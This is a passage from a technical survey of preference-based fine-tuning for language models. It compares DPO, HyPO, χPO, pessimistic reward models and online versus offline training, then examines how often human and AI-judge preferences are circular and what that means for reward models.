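Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, and averaged the results over three runs. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and a KL divergence of 27.1, compared with 42.2% and 44.9 for DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a divergence of 49.0, compared with 44.4% and 69.0 for DPO. Win rates for the smaller model varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so HyPO's gain in quality at that size is less certain than the fall in divergence.

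Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the last four layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. They note that HyPO still trails published PPO results on summarisation, which suggests that PPO's advantage there doesn't come from the KL penalty alone.

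DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses during training. Song and colleagues show that this can be useful, although it can resemble the failure in the counterexample. They describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which are equally likely under the reference policy. Only the first two appear in the data. Suppose the second beats the first with probability 0.73 and τ = 1. A policy that depends linearly on these features can only favour the second response over the first by favouring the third even more. The best fit gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both recorded responses have lost probability, which is an improvement if the third response is best. The data include no comparisons with it, so whether the policy improves depends on whether the features reflect what people value.

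### Does the KL penalty already provide pessimism?

PPO and DPO both include a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues describe the penalty used for InstructGPT as a way to introduce pessimism, and say their analysis gives a reason for using it. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak.

Their objection is that the logarithm in the KL divergence grows slowly. The earlier policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 1.1, but its average probability ratio, C(π), is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that a reward model's error on a policy's responses can grow with the square root of C(π). For this policy, the error could be roughly 100 times as large as on the recorded responses, and the KL penalty would hardly reflect that risk.

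They therefore add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and so rises with the ratio itself. Their method, χPO, needs only a small change to DPO. Write z⁺ and z⁻ for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) of the chosen and the rejected response. Where DPO uses log z, χPO uses φ(z) = z + log z:

L_χPO(π) = −E[log σ(τφ(z⁺) − τφ(z⁻))].

The full method also clips the difference inside σ. The logarithm remains because the chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, which invalidates the derivation that removes the reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can raise a response's probability by a factor of about 22,000. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

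Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's loss relative to a target policy π* is at most proportional to √(C(π*)/n), so it has a single-policy guarantee. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs drawn from the reference policy, bounded implicit rewards and a class of models that includes the best policy under the combined penalty. The best value of τ depends on how well the data cover the target, which a developer doesn't know. If the developer chooses τ without this knowledge, the bound grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

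An example with four responses shows how the penalties differ. The reference policy gives a safe response with probability 1/2, each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000, and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner can find out which only from the data. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, and the fitted reward model may then assign the higher reward to the wrong one.

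If that happens and τ = 0.07, the DPO policy gives the bad rare response 56% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.22, less than the reference policy's 0.25. With the same mistaken reward model and the same τ, χPO gives the bad response 0.4% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.495. Raising τ to 0.15 improves DPO's average to 0.47 because the mistaken reward then has less influence on the policy, but it also makes the poor response more likely. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every value of τ.

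They also examine a simpler remedy that adds a term to the DPO loss to keep the probability of the reference policy's responses high. They prove that this remedy lacks a single-policy guarantee unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

Xu and colleagues build pessimism into the reward model instead. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model. In each step, the starting policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the current reward model scores them. Training lowers the score of the top response relative to that of a reference response, while keeping the reward model accurate on the recorded comparisons. This tends to lower high scores that come from extrapolation and preserve those that the labels support. The last stage trains a policy on the resulting scores.

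This procedure has a single-policy guarantee of its own, again under the Bradley–Terry model and with the true reward in the class. The guarantee covers policies that sample several responses and return the one with the highest score. With 64 samples per prompt, PET raised the win rate of such a policy against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then used PPO, which their proof doesn't cover:

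| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty (KL divergence) | Win rate without KL penalty (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, and the best policy moved far from the reference policy without losing quality. But on this task the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, and the 0.6-point difference is too small to show which is better. Using both lowered the win rate, perhaps because the penalty ruled out good policies that the pessimistic scores alone would have allowed.

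Other results from the same experiments also show smaller differences than the theory might suggest. On summarisation, DPO had a win rate of 38.8% and χPO 39.2%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET with PPO scored 98.3%, DPO 95.0% and χPO 92.8%. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO because its code was unavailable, so its scores may understate its performance. The review task used only about a quarter of the usual data, and the model that scored the results had also supplied the preference labels. PET's clearest advantage therefore comes from a setting with few labels and one consistent judge, where the Bradley–Terry assumption is easier to satisfy than with a varied group of people.

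## Why fresh samples help, and when they do not

PPO with a frozen reward model uses no human judgements beyond those in the original dataset, yet it often produces a better policy than DPO trained on the same dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is odd because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no calculation on a dataset can add information about people's preferences. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information in the dataset, and sampling from the policy adds none.

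They also prove that, under ideal conditions, if the two-stage method chooses its reward model from exactly the set of rewards that DPO's policies imply, it finds the same best fit as DPO and ends up with the same policy, however few labels there are and however poorly they cover the possible responses. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs wider coverage than PPO. Their proof limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so the two methods choose from different sets of functions.

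The proof also assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the best fit. If fresh samples help in practice, part of the reason must be how real networks learn from the labels.

### A controlled comparison

Tang and colleagues measured the advantage of fresh samples in a setting where they could check every comparison. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this "golden" model to relabel the original pairs and later to evaluate the trained policies.

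Offline policies learned from the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. Online policies used the same loss on pairs that the current policy had just generated, and a smaller preference model picked the winner of each pair. Since this preference model had learned only from the relabelled pairs, both kinds of training relied on the same labels. The policies and this preference model each had 770 million parameters.

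The comparison used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Each policy's score was its win rate against a fixed opponent trained online with labels from the golden model.

A policy that trains for longer or with a smaller τ moves further from the reference policy, which affects its win rate. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. They tried three learning rates, three values of τ and two training lengths for the offline policies, but only one setting for the online ones, which should have favoured offline training.

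For both online and offline training, the win rate first rose with divergence, then fell as over-optimisation set in. At equal divergence, the online policies generally did better. Their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, by a larger margin for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

### Five explanations

Online training might outperform offline training because it generates more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy starts from the same point and gets the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs, which left the coverage of responses unchanged but meant that the policy no longer saw each pair at the stage of training when it was generated. Offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than on the original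 dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance. Coverage over the whole run was therefore not enough, and the policy benefited from seeing responses close to those it was currently producing.

Poor responses in the original datasets might also limit offline training. Tang and colleagues replaced the original data with pairs of responses from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the reference policy. Under IPO's theory, the trained policy should improve on the policy that generated the data, but here it was far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the generating policy could produce every possible response.

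Experiments with further datasets showed that the responses should be close to those of the reference policy, because training starts from that policy. Offline training did better when each pair contained one response from the reference policy and one from an online policy after 800 steps than when the two responses came from the online policy at 800 and 4,000 steps. Both datasets contained clear contrasts between better and worse responses, but a policy near the start of training rarely writes anything like the responses in the second. It was also hard to find better training data than the original pairs. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference policy on both responses in every pair, so those pairs already resembled its output.

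A third possibility is that the preference model is better than an offline policy at telling good responses from bad. A policy can act as a classifier by picking the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference policy. The preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But accuracy did not predict a policy's win rate. Online policies generated better responses even though they classified fewer than 50% of the original pairs correctly.

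Offline training improved classification, but this improvement did little for generation. Both online and offline training lowered the probability of the winning responses in the dataset, and offline training lowered it more. An offline policy can therefore learn to rank a recorded pair correctly while generating responses unlike either one. An online policy trains only on responses it is likely to generate, so its updates act directly on its own output. However, no policy in the experiment could classify its own samples significantly better than chance, which suggests that all of them were far from optimal.

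Tang and colleagues also tested whether the IPO loss caused the advantage of online training. They replaced it with a simpler loss that raises the probability of the winning response and doesn't use the losing one. Online training kept its advantage except on the Chatbot Arena data, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on shuffled online data did as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the difference between online and offline training than it does with IPO.

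Larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it. In two of the three tasks, offline training on shuffled online data caught up faster than offline training on the original data, so coverage may matter more relative to data order as models grow.

These experiments used small models, and a single network stood in for human judges. The online policies had another advantage because their labels came from a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and doesn't have to score each one, whereas an offline policy used as a classifier compares two separate scores. Tang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with an ordinary reward model.

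### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on summarisation, using Pythia language models. They started the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned network, trained both on the same human comparisons, and added only one layer to the reward model to produce a score. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt and paired the ones that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both training methods used the DPO loss with the same settings.

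Online training still did better, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, and did so more than a second pass over the human data. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not.

Swamy and colleagues found that several explanations accounted for only part of the result. Better control of the KL divergence could not explain it, because both kinds of training used the same regularisation. Extra samples did not seem to make the search for a good policy easier either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. A round of online training still improved on offline DPO when the researchers replaced the human data with pairs from the reference policy alone, labelled by GPT-4o, so the result does not seem to depend only on reward models benefiting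 more than policies from varied training data.

They propose instead that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model reads the finished text. A policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so it needs to take account of every way the text might continue. For the best policy, the probability of token a after the partial text s is proportional to

Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), summed over all responses y that begin with s followed by a.

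Even if r is a simple function, such as a penalty for leaving out the main point, this sum may be complicated. DPO has to learn the sum directly from the labels, whereas the two-stage method learns only r from them and gets the rest by computation.

The argument assumes that the task's reward function is simpler than the corresponding policy, that even large networks need fewer labels to learn simpler functions, and that policy training finds a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward. Under these assumptions, the two-stage method searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The smaller search is less likely to end in a poor policy when labels are limited, but this advantage should disappear with unlimited labels, because the data would then fully determine the policy.

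Two results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy identified good summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than networks of the same kind that computed their scores from token probabilities, as DPO does.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where online training should stop helping. The first task was writing two-word summaries, which leaves almost nothing to plan. A round of online training after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. For the second task, they ranked full-length summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging summaries by ROUGE-L would require knowing the reference for each prompt, and anyone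 who knew it could write it out. Online training did not improve the policy on this task, but another pass of offline DPO did, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

The two-word test doesn't distinguish this explanation from coverage, because there are far fewer two-word summaries for a dataset to cover. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because it used summaries of normal length. But its result also fits a simpler explanation, that fresh samples help whenever the reward model is accurate on them, whatever makes it accurate. Nobody directly measured how simple the reward or the policy was. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

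Swamy and colleagues' explanation also makes the Bradley–Terry assumption more important. The reward model reduces the number of labels needed because it restricts the search to policies that suit a single scale of quality. They note that circular preferences don't fit such a scale and suggest pairwise preference models as a possible remedy.

### Coverage that improves with each round

The puzzle disappears if a judge labels the new responses, because each round then adds information. Kim and colleagues show that later labels can also be more informative than earlier ones. If training on the first batch raises the probability of a good response from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the next batch of the same size contains about 100 times as many copies of it, so the labels measure its quality much more precisely.

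Their proof covers policies of the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), where φ(y) lists known features of the response and θ holds the weights to be learned. Coverage here means how much the sampled responses vary in these features. The coefficient C is the largest factor by which any combination of features varies more under the target policy than under a sampling policy whose weights lie within distance R of the target's. The first batch must contain at least about C comparisons. After that, each round of on-policy DPO moves the weights closer to the target's, which improves coverage and makes the next round more accurate.

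Any offline method needs at least about C/ε² comparisons from the reference policy in the worst case to bring the error in the weights down to ε. For on-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues give a requirement of the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², which they summarise as C ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, C is multiplied by 10,000 in the offline bound and by only 4.6 in the on-policy summary, but this comparison overstates the difference because the summary omits R²/ε². Even with perfect coverage, estimating the weights precisely from noisy labels takes many comparisons.

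In the hard problem that Kim and colleagues construct for offline methods, C is roughly e^R. With ε = 0.01 and constant factors left out, the requirements are as follows:

| | R = 7, C ≈ 1,100 | R = 14, C ≈ 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: C/ε² | 11 million | 12 billion |
| On-policy, coverage term: C ln(R/ε) | 7,200 | 8.7 million |
| On-policy, precision term: R²/ε² | 490,000 | 2.0 million |
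| On-policy total (the larger term) | 490,000 | 8.7 million |

On-policy DPO needs about 22 times fewer comparisons in the first case and about 1,400 times fewer in the second. Fresh samples therefore help most when the reference policy covers the target poorly. Kim and colleagues infer that a developer with a limited number of labels should collect more early in training, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

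If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the judge's labels match them exactly, the target policy stays the same from round to round, and each update can bring the trained policy closer to it. With cyclic preferences, the scores that best fit a batch depend on which responses it contains. The target therefore moves as the policy changes, and repeated rounds may never converge.

Kim and colleagues separately consider methods that use a frozen reward model and train the policy to reproduce the difference between two reward scores. This difference carries more information than a win or a loss and has no random noise. The error can then shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs in each round, but it never falls below the error of the reward model. Fresh samples can bring the policy closer to the best policy for the reward model without making the reward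 model reflect human preferences more accurately.

The researchers also tested on-policy DPO with frozen reward models. On summarisation, five rounds of fresh samples steadily improved a Pythia model, while five passes over the first round's pairs brought early gains that levelled off and then partly reversed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with three passes over fixed pairs, and to 45.4% with three rounds of fresh pairs instead. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the version trained on fixed pairs did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions.

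### How often to refresh the samples

Generating new responses at every step is slow, so it matters how old the samples can be. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the samples' age by generating responses with a separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and updating that copy after a set number of training steps. Offline DPO never updated the copy, and online DPO updated it after every step. They call the settings in between semi-online.

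For chat, a frozen reward model ranked the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct one. The comparison also included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Copy updated | Chat: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Mathematics: Math500 accuracy |
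|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | not reported | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7% | not reported |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Semi-online training roughly matched online training on both tasks, and both were clearly better than offline DPO. The standard errors were between 1.0 and 1.6 points, so the results do not reliably rank the semi-online and online DPO runs against each other. The results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm. Old samples become a problem only once the policy differs greatly from the one that generated them. Developers can therefore generate responses in large parallel batches without losing much of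 the benefit of online training.

The chat results are more surprising than the mathematics results because the reward model was frozen, so new samples added no new human judgements. In mathematics, every checked answer added information that the offline pairs lacked, yet the improvement over offline DPO was only about five points. The two scores measure different things, so the improvements aren't directly comparable, but the large improvement in chat shows that fresh samples can help a great deal without new human labels. However, AlpacaEval relies on an AI judge, whose preferences may overlap with the reward model's.

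### When a fixed dataset does as well

More offline data can sometimes make up for the lack of fresh samples. *LIONs* (2024) began with a policy trained by offline DPO on 10,000 pairs and added one round of online training with 10,000 samples. The resulting policy performed about as well as one trained by offline DPO on 100,000 pairs. The online round helped mainly on chat tests and had little effect on knowledge tests. A developer who already has a large public dataset may therefore gain little from generating a small number of new pairs.

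The choice of pairs can matter as much as their number. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested labeling pairs by model size, a shortcut later used for OLMo 3. It applied DPO to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official version, whose chosen responses came from much stronger models. With chosen responses from a small Llama model, Tülu's score on a test of school mathematics rose by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model did worse on that test than Tülu.

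This result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that good responses aren't essential for offline training, but it is harder to reconcile with their finding that a clear contrast helps little when both responses come from policies far from the starting point. The models, tasks and ways of choosing pairs all differ, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. The experiment compares two offline datasets, so it doesn't show that well-chosen fixed pairs can match online training.

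Theoretical work supports combining offline data with fresh samples. Bose and colleagues argue that purely online methods waste the coverage an existing dataset provides. They prove that their hybrid method can use offline pairs to reduce the number of new labels it needs, even when no offline method could learn a good policy from those pairs alone. Kim and colleagues also design the fixed part of the data. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen so that the labels are as informative as possible about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on how well the reference policy covers the target. Computing this distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and they didn't test the method on a language model. Both proofs assume Bradley–Terry preferences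 and new labels from a judge.

Fresh samples can also fail to help because the reward model scores them unreliably. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. An offline dataset limits this problem because the reward model labels the pairs once, before the policy can adapt to its errors.

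Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which is the condition for such a loop. The gains in Danish are small, though, and come from one model, so they show that online training can fail but not how often.

Repeated rounds can also go wrong if each round uses the previous policy as its reference. With the same reward model throughout, the policy after K rounds is

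π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/τ),

which is what a single round would produce with τ/K in place of τ. With two equally likely responses, a reward gap of 2 and τ = 1, the better response's probability rises from 0.88 after one round to 0.99995 after five, so the policy ends up giving almost no other answer. Kim and colleagues observed a mild decline with REBEL, a method that works in this way. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose to 43.8% after three rounds and slipped to 42.9% after five. When they subtracted the reward that the policy had already absorbed in earlier rounds, the win rate was still rising at the fifth round, where it reached 44.1%.

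## Transitivity, the ways it fails, and how often

Most of the proofs about coverage, pessimism and fresh samples assume the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out circular preferences. How much this matters depends on how common such preferences are, but they are hard to count because careless labelling produces circles even when the judges' real preferences contain none.

### Weak and strong transitivity

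Weak stochastic transitivity restricts only which response wins more often. For any responses x, y and z,

if P(x ≻ y) ≥ 0.5 and P(y ≻ z) ≥ 0.5, then P(x ≻ z) ≥ 0.5.

Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how often it wins. Under the same two conditions,

P(x ≻ z) ≥ max(P(x ≻ y), P(y ≻ z)).

For example, if x beats y 80% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, x has to beat z at least 80% of the time.

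The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong form. The reward gap between x and z is the sum of the two smaller gaps:

r(x) − r(z) = [r(x) − r(y)] + [r(y) − r(z)].

If neither of these gaps is negative, their sum is at least as large as each of them. The win probability rises with the gap, so x beats z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that strong transitivity holds for a wider family of models, in which a judge adds random noise to a fixed score for each response and picks the response with the higher total. The noise must be independent and follow the same distribution for every response.

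Strong transitivity doesn't imply the Bradley–Terry model. If x beats y, y beats z and x beats z, each with probability 0.6, the preferences are strongly transitive. Under Bradley–Terry, however, odds multiply along the chain, so x would have to beat z with probability 0.69.

A preference cycle violates the weak form of transitivity. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define it as a sequence of three or more responses in which each beats the next more than half the time and the last beats the first. They prove that, if no pair is tied, some reward function gives the winner of every pair the higher score exactly when there is no cycle. A cycle rules out such a function whatever formula turns scores into probabilities.

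Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Researchers looking for cycles therefore need to check only triples.

In the three-response example, A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.6. Weak transitivity would require A to beat C at least half the time, and strong transitivity at least 90% of the time, but C beats A 70% of the time. The product of the odds around the loop also measures the conflict. Under Bradley–Terry it is always 1, and here it is 9 × 1.5 × 2.33, or 31.5.

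Preferences can also violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle. If x beats y and y beats z with probability 0.9, but x beats z with probability only 0.6, a reward model can rank the items correctly but can't match all three probabilities, because scores that fit the first two predict that x beats z 99% of the time.

### One person with several criteria

A person who uses different criteria for different comparisons can end up with circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with five gambles:

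| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a circle, without a number. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked about equally likely to win, while the difference in prize was easy to see. Someone who ignores the small difference in chances will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is obvious, so the same person may choose e over a.

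Tversky picked eight of 18 students because their choices in a preliminary session suggested this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most usually took the larger prize when the gambles were adjacent and the better chance when they were far apart. Because he selected the participants, the experiment shows that some people make circular choices but not how many.

Responses to a prompt also differ in several ways at once. A judge might overlook a small loss of accuracy and choose the livelier of two similar answers. After several such choices, the liveliest answer may contain obvious errors, and the judge may then prefer the dull, accurate answer from the first comparison.

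### Consistent people with circular majorities

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be circular even when each person's ranking is consistent, and Chawla and colleagues trace the problem back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. Suppose one voter ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward model can represent these majority preferences, even though a separate reward model could represent each voter's ranking perfectly.

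David McGarvey proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. His construction makes x beat y by adding two voters. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining responses below them in some order. The other ranks the remaining responses in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two voters agree only about x and y, so their votes cancel on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern with at most n(n − 1) voters for n responses. For a cycle of three, the construction gives Condorcet's three rankings, each held by two voters.

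McGarvey's theorem concerns the direction of each majority, and the majorities in his construction can be very small. With nine responses, each winner gets 37 of 72 votes. Consistent people cannot produce cycles of any strength. Someone with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three claims that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Averaging over the population gives

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

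Condorcet's voters reach this limit exactly, with a probability of 2/3 for each pair. In the three-response example the sum is 2.2, so no group of people with strict rankings could have these preferences. At least one judge in five would personally have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random mistakes can't explain the excess, because they pull every probability towards 0.5 and lower the sum. Real data could also exceed the limit if different groups of people judged the three pairs.

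Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) use the same limit in *Transitivity of Preferences* to dispute Tversky's conclusion. They argue that a person's preferences may change from one moment to the next. A participant who sometimes cares more about the prize and sometimes more about the chance of winning could have a consistent ranking at every moment, but over 20 repetitions their choices could still break weak transitivity, as the votes of Condorcet's three voters do.

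They therefore ask whether the observed frequencies could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. For up to five options, which covers Tversky's gambles, checking that the limit holds for every triple in both directions is enough. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found many of the results compatible with transitive preferences and concluded that there was no clear evidence of circular preferences in individuals.

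Even if their argument is correct, a single reward model can't predict a person's choice frequencies when they form a cycle. This is true whether the person has circular preferences or switches between consistent ones, but the possible remedies differ. A developer could in principle separate a mixture of consistent rankings and fit a score to each, whereas no score fits circular preferences.

### Cycles from noise alone

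Suppose a judge flips a coin to label each pair in a triple. The three labels have eight equally likely combinations, two of which are cyclic, so on average 25% of triples look cyclic even though the judge has no preferences.

Real preferences lower this rate only slowly. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6, there is no cycle in the preferences. With one independent label per pair, the probability of a cycle in the labels is

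0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The same calculation gives a general limit. Let p be the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C), q the smaller, and s the probability that A beats C. If all three are at least 0.5, the probability of circular labels is

pq(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − q)s = pq − s(p + q − 1).

This probability falls as s rises, and strong transitivity requires s to be at least p, so the probability is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 25%.

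Ordinary disagreement between annotators can alone produce a noticeable share of false cycles. If every pair were equally hard to judge, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that each picked the preferred response with probability 0.84, and 13% of triples would have circular labels. If instead only responses A and B, and B and C, were that hard to judge, and the Bradley–Terry model held, A would beat C 97% of the time and 5% of such triples would be circular.

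A cycle rate of a few per cent in data with one label per pair is therefore weak evidence of circular preferences. If the labels are independent, a rate above 25% would rule out strong transitivity but not weak transitivity. For example, if A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time, half of the labelled triples would be circular. Triples like the three-response example would have circular labels 39% of the time.

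Repeated labels can distinguish real cycles from noise because the observed win rate on each pair approaches the preference probability as labels accumulate. Most of the labels are needed for the pair whose preference probability is closest to 0.5. In the three-response example, B beats C with probability 0.6. A test with a 5% risk of a false positive needs about 150 labels on this pair to have an 80% chance of detecting that B is preferred. Repetition doesn't remove a systematic bias, such as a habit of choosing whichever response appears first.

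Some kinds of noise also create real cycles. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that preferences can be intransitive when a judge's scores vary and the response with the higher sampled score wins. Suppose an AI judge scores responses from 1 to 9. It gives A a score of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7. A outscores B in five of the nine possible combinations, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. More sampling would confirm this cycle. Comparing average scores would remove it, because all three average 5.

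### How often votes are circular

Elections with ranked ballots are one of the few sources of complete rankings from many people. In *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, Van Deemen (2014) reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections and counted 25 cycles in majority preferences, or 9.4%. The true rate may be lower, since researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

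Cycles become much rarer as the number of voters grows. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked voting, analysed more than 10,000 non-political polls in *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections* (2024). About 17% of polls with at least ten voters had no option that beat every other, compared with 2.1% of polls with at least 100 voters. Many of the cycles in small polls may therefore be due to chance in who voted. However, Liu and colleagues cite a study by Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) that found a cycle in the preferences of a large electorate.

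These figures don't transfer directly to language models. Voters often rank candidates by how close they are to the voter's own position on a single political scale, and majorities cannot be circular if everyone uses the same scale this way. Responses to an open-ended prompt may differ along several scales, which leaves more room for cycles. A model can also give countless responses, far more than the handful of options usually on a ballot.

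### Do more responses make cycles certain?

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. In their model, each of m judges independently draws a strict ranking of n responses, and the majority of these judges decides each pair. With at least three judges,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds when all rankings are equally likely. It also holds under the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A judge draws a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then draws the next response from those that remain, and so on. As n grows, the weights must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum.

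A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Three judges who each rank three responses at random have 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 of which produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1/18. If n responses are divided into groups of three, the order within one group is independent of the order within another, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3).

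| Number of responses | Chance of at least one cycle with three judges |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 9 | at least 16% |
| 30 | at least 44% |
| 120 | at least 90% |
| 300 | at least 99.7% |

The true chances are higher for more than three responses, because cycles can also involve responses from different groups.

Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers y to y′ is λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley–Terry model with r(y) = log λ, so the population's preferences have no cycles and a reward model could represent them exactly, contrary to Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models almost certainly cannot capture human preferences. The cycles in their analysis come from the small panel, whose majority is an unreliable estimate of the population's preferences.

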